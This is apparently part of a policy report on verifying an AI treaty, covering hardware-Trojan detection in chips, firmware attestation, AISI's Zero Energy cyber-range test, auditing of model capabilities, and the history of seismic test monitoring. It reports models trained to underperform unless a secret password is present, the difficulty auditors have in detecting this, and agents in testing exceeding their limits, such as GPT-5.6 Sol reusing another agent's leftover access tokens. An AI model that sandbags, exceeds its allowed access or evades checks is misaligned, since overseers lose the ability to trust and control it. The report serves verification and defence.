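The fullest public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues in Bochum, Germany. It compared four chips with their design files, one chip from each of the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so Thorben Moos altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. He made ten changes to each file. Four made the chip look as if someone had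 added a working cell in the factory, and six as if someone had replaced one. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing where they were.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
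| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The search found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms. An analyst can check a few hundred suspicious cells by eye, so the false alarms are tolerable. The three misses are more worrying because all were on the newest chip. Six replacements per chip are too few to give a reliable detection rate. Moos also placed the changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose the ones that are hardest to see.

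Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used the same images to find out what such an attacker could do. They compared the positions of the vias instead of whole images and found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first search had missed. But false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software mistook bright flaws in the images for vias.

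They then looked for cells that look the same but have different functions. The 28-nanometre cell library, the catalogue of standard cells that designers use for that process, contained five pairs with identical via patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one pair each, and the 65-nanometre library had some near matches. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. To show the danger, the team designed a small processor and swapped two cells in its 28-nanometre version. The circuit that checks permissions then approved every request, so any program could have read protected memory. The team did not manufacture the processor, but the altered cells would have looked normal in images like those from 2023.

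Sharper pictures of the same kind would not solve this, because the vias are in the same places. A more expensive technique that shows how the factory has chemically treated the silicon might separate some of the pairs. Designers can also address the problem by leaving out some kinds of cell. When Dorschel and colleagues barred nine kinds from the 28-nanometre design, the chip's area grew by only 0.013%. But designers have to do this before manufacture, so it can't help with the millions of AI chips already in data centres.

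Current AI chips are much harder to examine than any of these. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's processors, began volume production at 28 nanometres in 2011. It makes the Blackwell processor on a process about five generations newer, with transistors built as raised fins instead of lying flat. Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alike cells will become more common as features shrink, although only one 28-nanometre library supports the trend. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise using 7-nanometre designs rather than manufactured chips. Four teams with a total of 23 designers tried to harden layouts against tampering, but three attackers still found weaknesses in highly optimised ones.

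Large chips also take a long time to image. The Bochum team imaged slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip in 36 hours. The processor in an H200, the chip in the recent power-monitoring experiments, covers 814 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image the lowest layer alone, and the H200's finer features would slow it down further. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could go much faster by grinding several copies of the chip down to different layers and scanning them all at once, with many electron beams on each. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so this would require many chips and microscopes.

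X-rays might eventually show a chip's circuits without destroying them. Dorschel and colleagues note that the sharpest X-ray methods currently need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. In 2024, researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland resolved details of about 4 nanometres, but in a tiny piece they had cut from a commercial chip.

Electrical measurement is much cheaper. Extra or altered circuits slightly change a chip's power draw and electromagnetic emissions. A laboratory can therefore measure a few chips, take them apart to confirm that they are unaltered, and compare the rest against their measurements. Dorschel and colleagues recommend such tests as routine but expect them to miss a well-made Trojan. Swapping two cells among millions barely changes the power draw, and a Trojan that activates only on a rare trigger may do nothing during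 the test.

### Firmware

To let an inspector check its firmware, the chip computes a hash of the code as it starts up. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. The chip signs the hash with its private key, and the inspector compares the hash with that of the approved version. This takes little time and does not damage the chip.

Because firmware takes part in measuring itself, malicious firmware could report the hash of the approved version, as Baker and colleagues point out. To rule this out, a laboratory might have to open some chips and read the memory that holds the first start-up code. Inspectors also need to know that the approved firmware kept running after the check. They could demand reports at random times, or rely on a counter inside the chip that advances whenever other firmware is running.

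Past security features give little reason for confidence. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features. They also note that NVIDIA's AI chips lack a separate security module, which many of the experts they interviewed recommended. Researchers with small budgets could exploit those vulnerabilities, and a state would have far more money and could keep the chips for as long as it liked.

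### How many chips to examine

Inspectors can use the most revealing method only on a sample of chips, because it destroys the chip. If a share *f* of the chips is altered and inspectors examine *n* at random, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, the same formula used for sampling intervals of a training run.

The share of altered chips that matters depends on what a cheat could do with them. In the same 100 days, about 1,160 of the 116,000 chips in the example run, or 1%, could complete a hidden run of 10^25 operations, the size at which developers must notify the European Commission.

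| Chips examined | Chance of picking an altered chip if 1% are altered | Chance if 0.1% are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Inspectors would need about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of picking one from a hidden cluster of that size. At $35,000 a chip, they would destroy about $10 million of hardware from a cluster worth $4 billion, and a government could afford that loss. The real obstacle is microscope time, because at the Bochum team's speed, one microscope would take more than a thousand years to photograph 300 whole H200 processors.

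Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only certain parts of each chip, such as its security circuits. If those parts covered one square millimetre, a single microscope could photograph their lowest layer on all 300 chips in about fifteen months, and ten microscopes could do it in seven weeks. The inspectors would still have to confirm that the rest of the chip depends on those circuits, because a cheater could leave them in place as a decoy.

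The table also assumes that the laboratory recognises an altered chip when it examines one. If every altered chip contains the same pair of look-alike cells, the laboratory will miss the change 300 times, and a larger sample won't help.

How inspectors should choose chips to examine also depends on how the cheat altered them. A factory prints chips using a set of masks, which work like stencils. If someone altered the only set, every chip has the same change and examining one is enough. A more careful cheat would mix a small batch of altered chips with unaltered ones and steer inspectors towards the unaltered ones, so inspectors must choose chips themselves from a complete list. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist this, because a list of all their chips' locations could help an attacker. They describe hardware that would let a verifier monitor chips without learning exactly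 where they are. That may work for monitoring, but inspectors need to be able to find the chips they pick to take apart.

### Who examines chips now

Commercial reverse-engineering firms have the most public experience with new chips. TechInsights, based in Ottawa, takes products apart for chip makers, patent lawyers and investors. In 2024 it opened Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, and found a processor made by TSMC, although US export rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. Its analysts could recognise the manufacturer without a design file because they had taken apart so many chips. An AI inspectorate would need this skill to check that a chip is the model a state declared. But these firms usually study how a chip works and seldom search every cell for sabotage. Their neutrality is also open to dispute. In October 2025 China put TechInsights on its list of "unreliable entities"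 and barred Chinese organisations from working with it.

The US Defense Department looks for sabotage in chips. Its Defense Microelectronics Activity in California accredits trusted chip suppliers, and its Joint Federated Assurance Center connects laboratories that test military hardware, including the Navy's at Crane, Indiana. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set a goal of imaging every layer of a 10-nanometre chip within 25 days. If its contractors achieved that, the United States is well ahead of the published work but still short of what a current AI chip would require.

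Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico is unusual in having staff who know both how to examine a chip and how to design an inspection that a suspicious host will accept. It makes chips for nuclear weapons in its own plant and has designed tags and seals for arms control since the Cold War. One tag contained reflective particles whose random arrangement uniquely identified each missile. However, Sandia's chips are many generations older than NVIDIA's, and China would be very unlikely to send its hardware to a nuclear weapons laboratory.

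European governments license private laboratories to certify the chips in bank cards and passports. These include Serma in France, TÜVIT in Germany and SGS Brightsight in the Netherlands, and the French research institute CEA-Leti does similar work. Their engineers attack chips with lasers, needles and power measurements, and are used to handling manufacturers' confidential designs. Many countries recognise the resulting certificates. But a card chip is tiny compared with an AI processor, and the manufacturer normally pays for the evaluation and wants the chip to pass. The laboratory tests whether an outsider could break into the chip, and mostly assumes the manufacturer is honest. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office also has some of this expertise, since it took part in the Bochum experiment.

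In China, the industry ministry's Fifth Electronics Research Institute, also called CEPREI, tests the reliability of electronic parts and investigates why they fail, which requires much of the same equipment as examining chips. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center helps decide which processors government offices may buy. Foreign analysts widely link it to the Ministry of State Security, so the United States would probably treat its inspectors as spies. Outsiders know little about how well either body could examine an advanced chip. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and NVIDIA denied installing any. The regulator published no laboratory findings with the accusation, so no other country could check it.

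### The British centre that examined Huawei

Britain has examined a foreign company's equipment over a sustained period. In 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and gave it access to source code. Around forty staff with British security clearance did the work, and from 2014 a board led by a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw it.

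After years of access, the centre still could not confirm that the source code it had read was the code running in British networks, because compiling the same code twice did not reliably produce identical software. By 2018 the board would give only limited assurance that it could manage the risks to national security. The centre also found serious defects, which British officials attributed to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state.

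Reaching that judgement took years of work on one company's products, and chip inspectors would face a similar task in matching chips to a design file. Huawei also had a reason to cooperate with the centre, because it wanted to keep selling to British phone companies. Treaty inspectors might not have that advantage. Even with it, British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for Huawei's future products once new US sanctions in 2020 had cut the company off from its usual chip supply. The government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

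### Dependence on the makers

For most AI chips in use outside China, NVIDIA holds the design file, the keys that approve firmware and the list of correct hashes. TSMC holds the masks and the details of the cell library. For Chinese chips, Huawei and the manufacturer SMIC often hold the equivalent materials. A Chinese inspector in Texas would therefore depend on NVIDIA, and an American inspector in Guizhou would depend on Huawei.

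The Bochum method compares a chip with its original design, which Puschner and colleagues assume is free of backdoors. That is reasonable for a company checking its own supplier, but a rival state has to consider that the designer may have put a backdoor in the design. Baker and colleagues conclude that the verifier would then need to check the design itself as well as whether the chip matches it. The verifier could ask the designer for the code that describes the circuits and run the software that turns this code into a layout. But that can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for one design, and the result may differ between runs.

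Chip makers guard these files closely. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure might harm them less than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading designs. NVIDIA's lawyers would probably still object.

Without the file, a laboratory can still compare chips with one another, which would reveal a chip that differs from the others but not a backdoor that they all share.

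An agreement could reduce this dependence by giving the chips a smaller role in verification. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could secure its own meters and network taps more easily than the owner's processors, because it could buy the parts from suppliers it trusts. If the parties relied on the meters and taps, inspectors would mainly have to confirm the model and number of chips, which existing laboratories could largely do.

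### Gaps in the skill

The detailed public evidence on finding altered cells comes from four small chips, because Dorschel and colleagues reused the images from a 2023 study. Three researchers worked on both studies. A laboratory could test the method on an AI processor if NVIDIA and TSMC gave it some chips and a design file with secret changes, but the companies have little commercial reason to do so. The equipment is also expensive. Steffen Becker, who worked on both studies, told COMPAMED, a medical technology trade fair, that a better electron microscope is a multi-million-dollar investment.

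Few specialists have worked on the problem as a treaty would pose it. Many of the computer security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said it differed from the threats they usually study. They normally trust at least one of a chip's designer, factory and owner, but a treaty inspector has to allow for all three working together under a government's orders.

The OPCW sends chemical laboratories prepared samples to test their abilities, but no international body does this to find out which chip laboratories can detect tampering. A defence laboratory may be able to do far more than the published studies suggest, but a rival government would have no way to tell.

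## Testing models and the institutes that do it

Model auditing is the only one of the three skills that has dedicated government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists more than 100 technical staff, while just five people wrote all three recent studies on detecting training from power use. But these institutes mainly test models that developers have given them willingly. An auditor working under a treaty would often test a model whose owner wanted it to look weaker than it is.

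### What an audit consists of

Auditors need access to the model, and the kind of access limits what they can do. With an ordinary account, they can only send requests and read the answers. If the developer switches off the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, auditors can see what it could do for someone who bypassed them. With the weights (the file of parameters that makes up the model), they can retrain it, study its internal calculations and make sure nobody swaps it between tests. Developers guard the weights closely because anyone who copies them has the model.

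Capability tests range from question sets with known answers to tasks that take a model days. Some tests also measure people. In an uplift test, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it, and the auditors compare the results. Uplift tests suit dangers such as biological weapons, where auditors want to know how much further a novice would get with the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published draft guidance on uplift tests and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

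Auditors also run behaviour tests, which check whether a model lies, cheats or works around a restriction when a task gets difficult, and safeguard tests, which measure how much effort it takes to get a forbidden answer. In May 2026, four experts in AISI's London offices asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon and, when it refused, turned to a custom algorithm, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

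Training records help auditors interpret the scores. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers and scored too high. If the developer trained the model to do badly on certain subjects, the model's score will be too low. The records should also include the developer's own test results from different stages of training, which auditors can compare with their own.

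Finally, someone has to write down what the evidence means. This is easier if the parties have agreed in advance what would count as dangerous. For example, a model can receive OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity by inventing and carrying out a complete attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. An auditor can design a test around a definition like that.

### The Zero Energy test

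On 1 December 2026, AISI published a test of almost exactly that ability. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI had planted a route through that range for models to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, tested whether a model could find its own way through a network with no planted route.

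The new range, called Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. The network had separate user account systems for corporate, management and research computers. Its defences included signed or encrypted internal traffic, software that monitors each computer for attacks, and a special workstation for administrators.

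Each model started on a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details. Its goal was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the research system. It had no other instructions, no human help and no internet access. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the GPT-6.2 Astra runs took place between 10 and 13 November, on a version that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off for all three models.

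| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, out of those completed | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of model use | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs support a fairly strong conclusion if they all succeed, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time.

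AISI found that the models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the defences, testing these with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. AISI therefore thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

However, AISI had made a mistake in the range's router settings. As Zorz explains, the error let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected services and the servers that control user accounts without first breaking into the computers exposed to the outside. They still had no passwords, but they effectively started where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The test is therefore strong evidence of what the models can do from inside a network and weaker evidence that they could get in. AISI plans to test these two abilities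 separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Other conditions also favoured the models. No security team was watching, so the test can't show whether a model would have escaped notice. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. But the models might have done better with a human expert guiding them, better supporting software or a larger budget, and AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". It also accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

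At the median price per run, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in model use. The five months of specialist work were the expensive part, and AISI got only one round of testing from them before the range became too easy. Two models that succeed every time can still be compared on speed and cost, but the range can no longer show how much harder a target the better one could manage.

### When the developer may be lying

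OpenAI had little reason to hide anything from AISI. It supplied a model before release, allowed tests with the safeguards off, and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the highest danger rating on its own scale before AISI published. Under a treaty that restricted models with that rating, a developer would have good reason to want a lower one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that audits by people require "some access and trust", and rival states may offer little of either.

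Treaty auditors would have to show that the model they tested is the one in use. With the weights, they could do this in three steps:

1. The developer declares a hash of the weights, as a chip does for its firmware.
2. The auditors test a copy of the model that has the same hash.
3. Later, inspectors choose some of the answers that the public service has given, put the same requests to the tested copy, and compare.

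For the last step, the developer has to record the random numbers behind each answer. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so without those numbers even a genuine answer will not repeat. As with repeated training intervals, inspectors also have to allow small numerical differences without letting a slightly altered model pass.

A matching file is also only part of the product. Companies add instructions, filters and tools, and can change them in an afternoon. After AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards for the public and a more permissive version for approved security specialists. So even if the developer is honest, AISI's results do not describe what an ordinary customer can do with the model. A treaty would have to specify which version its limits apply to. Auditors would also have to rely on the compute accountants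 to find a second model running on undeclared chips.

It is harder still to show that a low score reflects low ability. Breaking into a network shows that a model can do it, unless the model found the answer somewhere. (The US institute has published research on AI agents cheating in evaluations.) But a model that fails may lack the ability, may have had poor instructions, or may be holding back. A developer could train it to fail unless a request contains a secret password. Testers without the password would then get low scores however many times they ran the model.

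Auditors who have the weights can briefly retrain the model on examples of the task. If its score rises sharply after very little training, the ability was probably there already. AISI researchers tried this in an exercise they published in December 2025. One team trained some of five models to underperform, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. A small amount of retraining brought back the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement alone did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

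The compute accountants could provide another clue. If a model took 10^27 operations to train but scores no better than models that took a hundredth as many, its owner should be able to explain why. The explanation may be innocent, because large training runs sometimes go wrong. Auditors can't settle the matter by examining the model's inner workings either. The UN board considers current methods for doing so inadequate for proving anything to another party.

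Developers may also refuse to show auditors their weights, and auditors may refuse to reveal their test questions because someone could train a model on them. The UN board suggests confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data hidden while the chip processes it. Both sides would inspect the testing program, supply their secret inputs, and see only the result. The board doubts that this would be secure against every state.

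Zero Energy suggests another problem with releasing only a result. The score alone, 12 out of 12, would not have shown how the models got in or that a badly configured router had helped them. Auditors need the full record of what a model did so that they can find their own mistakes, and a developer accused because of a score would ask to see that record.

### The institutes compared

The main government testers differ greatly in size and in what they can demand. The figures are the latest each has made public, and some for the smaller institutes date from 2024 or 2025.

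| Body | Staff and money | Power over developers | How it gets models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | None of its own | Agreements, often before release |
| US centre at NIST | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | None of its own | Voluntary agreements; downloads of public models |
| EU AI Office | About 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy officials | Can demand access, restrict models and impose fines | Legal request, for models on the EU market |
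| Japan AI Safety Institute | About 30 staff in 2025 | None; advisory | Agreements, including one with Anthropic |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | University centre, founded with S$50 million | None; research | Public models in joint tests |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | Launched in 2024 with plans for about 30 staff | None of its own; a ministry enforces the AI law | Cooperation with companies |
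| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million over four years | None; advisory | Agreement with Anthropic |
| China's internet regulator and research institutes | No combined figure | The regulator can keep a chatbot off the market | Registration before public launch |

AISI is the best equipped for testing. Besides its staff and budget, it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of publicly funded computing. It gets early access to models through what it calls close collaborations with companies, so a company that disliked its findings could presumably give it less access.

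The US centre began as the AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that in May 2026 the centre signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

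The centre's funding has not kept up with its duties. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculates that the centre had about $15 million in fiscal 2026: $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. IFP estimates that even a version limited to basic evaluations and standards needs $26 million a year. The centre can borrow expertise through a taskforce on national security testing, which had members from more than ten agencies by May, according to NIST. These agencies include the Energy Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), whose specialists know more about nuclear weapons and hacking than a civilian tester would.

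Its place in government has also become less certain. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing before release and gave roles to the Treasury Secretary and the director of the NSA. Later that month, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on advanced models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The centre is still publishing, and its recent work includes assessments of two models by the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the second of which came out in August.

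Those assessments are the closest any of these institutes regularly comes to treaty auditing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating adversaries' systems and looking for backdoors in them among the centre's tasks. The centre doesn't need Z.ai's cooperation, because anyone can download the company's published weights. Using those weights also settles which model the centre has tested. But this works only for models that a rival publishes, and the models most relevant to a treaty could be the ones it doesn't.

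The EU is the only one of these authorities outside China with broad powers to force a test. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents and to evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a serious risk. It can require access through the developer's normal interface or by other means, including source code, and may appoint outside experts. It can also restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help with evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which suggests that the AI Office does not have enough testers of its own. The law covers models that companies put on the European market, so a laboratory outside the EU that uses a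 powerful model only internally is largely out of reach.

China has had compulsory checks for longer. Since 2023, companies have had to register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public, and to test it with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The questions mostly concern what the chatbot says, including forbidden political content, rather than whether it could attack a network. Scientists who study such dangers work elsewhere, for instance at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published tests of leading models for cyber and biological risks. In February 2025, several Chinese institutions presented a joint association as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University and CAICT, the research academy that estimates China's computing capacity. The association gives foreign testers a contact in China, but it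 has no power to inspect Chinese companies.

The smaller institutes could be useful to a treaty because they have less to gain. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia would be a credible verifier because it has no advanced models of its own, so it has no developer to favour and little use for a rival's secrets. The article concedes that Beijing would not see Australia, a US ally, as neutral. Australia's AI institute has no mandate for verification, and the Canberra office that handles nuclear and chemical treaties has no mandate for AI. Singapore has a similar advantage and closer ties with both the US and China, but its institute is a university centre that would need to grow a great deal.

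### Testing together

For several countries to accept one finding, their auditors need to get the same result from the same model. The international network of AI institutes has tried this three times. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. The tests covered academic knowledge, several languages, and whether the model invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. Everyone could use the same weights and the tasks were not secret, but the teams still found that small differences in method could change the scores.

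Singapore led the second exercise in early 2025. The teams put more than 6,000 translated requests to two models in ten languages to test whether safeguards that work in English also work in languages such as Telugu and Swahili. They found that the safeguards' strength varied with the language and the type of harm. To save time, the testers used another AI model to rate whether each answer was safe, but its ratings did not always match those of human reviewers. The mismatch was larger in some languages than in others, so an institute that relied on the automatic ratings could have ranked the languages wrongly.

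The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which take many steps and use tools to complete a task. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The teams were more interested in their testing methods than in the scores. An agent's result can depend on how many steps it may take, how much randomness the testers allow and how many attempts they count. Testers who read the full record of a run sometimes find that the agent failed because the test was broken.

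China took part in none of the three, although the second included Mandarin and Cantonese. The United States helped to lead the first but is not listed as a participant in the other two. It still works directly with Britain, and NIST lists a more recent joint exercise by the two countries' institutes.

The teams in these exercises were friendly and disagreed honestly, and no developer was trying to mislead them. Seismologists from both sides of the Cold War, by contrast, ran joint trials of their monitoring network years before a test ban treaty existed. American and Chinese AI testers have not yet published a joint trial. They could start with a model that anyone can download, so neither country would have to reveal a secret.

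### Gaps in auditing

Good tests are in short supply. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, and in about the same time OpenAI went from a model that always failed it to one that always succeeded. A treaty would use up tests even faster. Once a rival's model has worked through a range, its developer may have a full record of it and could train the next model on that record, so auditors would need a new test for each serious inspection. For biological and nuclear dangers, the best questions may also draw on secret knowledge that no government would show to a rival.

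Testers also have to keep the models under control. In an earlier round of cyber testing in 2026, AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards, and models went beyond the limits of the test. AISI said they did so "to an extent and severity that we did not anticipate", according to CyberScoop. OpenAI acknowledged similar incidents at AISI and at the private testing company Irregular. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reused access tokens that another agent had left behind. Countries would probably stop giving their most dangerous models to an international inspectorate that let one reach the internet.

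Existing institutes would struggle to look impartial. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its interim director in mid-2026 came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. People with these backgrounds are good at the job, and few others have the experience, but a Chinese developer would hesitate to give them its model weights. The US centre would find it harder still to look impartial, because its official tasks include ensuring American dominance of international standards.

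Finally, nobody has shown that auditors can catch a government determined to hide a model's abilities. AISI's exercise with underperforming models pitted one group of researchers against another, using models they had trained for the purpose. A state could spend far longer hiding an ability and would know which detection methods the auditors had published. The institutes could measure how serious this problem is by exchanging models with hidden abilities and seeing which teams find those abilities. They could do this without a treaty, and without any AI company's permission if they used models with published weights.

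## How governments trained seismologists to detect nuclear tests

Governments faced a similar shortage of experts in 1958, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began to discuss a ban on nuclear tests. Only a few dozen institutions in the world practised seismology, the study of earthquakes and the waves they send through the ground. They usually kept their records on paper and rarely showed them to outsiders. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) notes that seismologists also had only one underground nuclear test to learn from. The United States had set off that test, Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957, with a force of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT).

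The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that seismometers had detected the Rainier test no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska. But that recording showed many other signals of about the same size within 24 hours, since about ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves as large as Rainier's. The commission ran the tests and opposed a ban, so ignorance may not fully explain the first figure. Still, few people outside government knew enough to object. The field relied on "a handful of dedicated workers, usually with minimal resources", according to the National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation*.

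### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The fastest seismic wave is the P-wave, which travels through the Earth much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing towards some stations and pulling away from others, so the ground at some of them first moves down.

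In 1958 this "first motion" was the only criterion that American, British and Soviet experts all accepted. It worked badly in practice because a P-wave often grows gradually out of the background noise, and nobody can tell which way it started. Western experts also pointed out that swapping a few wires in a seismometer would make an upward movement look like a downward one. Records from a station run by the suspected country were therefore poor evidence.

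A better test compares the sizes of two kinds of wave. Earthquakes and explosions both send waves through the Earth's interior and slower waves along its surface. In 1963, James Brune and two colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. When earthquakes and explosions produced equally large waves of another type, most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion.

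Seismologists could use this test together with some simple rules. If an event took place more than 30 kilometres underground, or more than 25 kilometres out at sea, they could treat it as an earthquake. Richards and Zavales cite later work showing that these rules identified 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 or more, and that surface waves identified the rest. (Magnitude measures the size of seismic waves, and each whole step means waves ten times larger.)

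### From Geneva to Vela Uniform

Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought that existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Two young American physicists calculated that a network would need about 650 stations to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

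Both sides recommended a system based on Penney's plan, but in January 1959 American diplomats told their Soviet counterparts that new underground tests in Nevada had produced weaker signals than expected. The Americans now thought that the network could reach 90% only for events of about 20 kilotons.

President Eisenhower's science adviser asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner how to improve the network without adding staffed posts. The panel met for two days in January, and its twelve signatories included several leading seismologists, the physicist Hans Bethe and the statistician John Tukey. In its first report, the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) suggested using 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, placing automatic stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions, and studying surface waves. The panel estimated that surface waves alone could identify at least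 a quarter of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. Experts therefore had the idea behind the better test in 1959 but lacked the recordings to show how well it worked.

The panel also complained that seismology had received less support than many other sciences. It recommended about $18 million a year for research and better instruments, plus $12 million a year for two years of experimental explosions. Before 1960, according to Richards and Zavales, pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support.

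The Defense Department began the research programme in September 1959 and gave it to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). The part on underground tests was called Vela Uniform. Bates (1961) reports in *Vela Uniform* that spending rose from $10 million in the first fiscal year to an annual rate of about $66 million in the second, which made it the country's largest project in the earth sciences. The second figure is about $700 million in today's prices, roughly eight times the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. No American institution had the range of skills to run all of it, so ARPA divided the work into about forty major contracts and had several other agencies manage them.

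Seismology received slightly less than half of this money. Total federal spending on seismological research was almost $30 million in 1961, according to the National Academies' *Major Federal Earthquake Programs*. The share was similar over the whole decade. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna's *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* puts the cost of Vela Uniform at about $450 million by 1970, while the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) counts $202 million for seismology before that year. Most of the difference probably went to things such as drilling and test explosions. Even $202 million is about $20 million a year, nearly thirty times what the field had received before.

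### What the money bought

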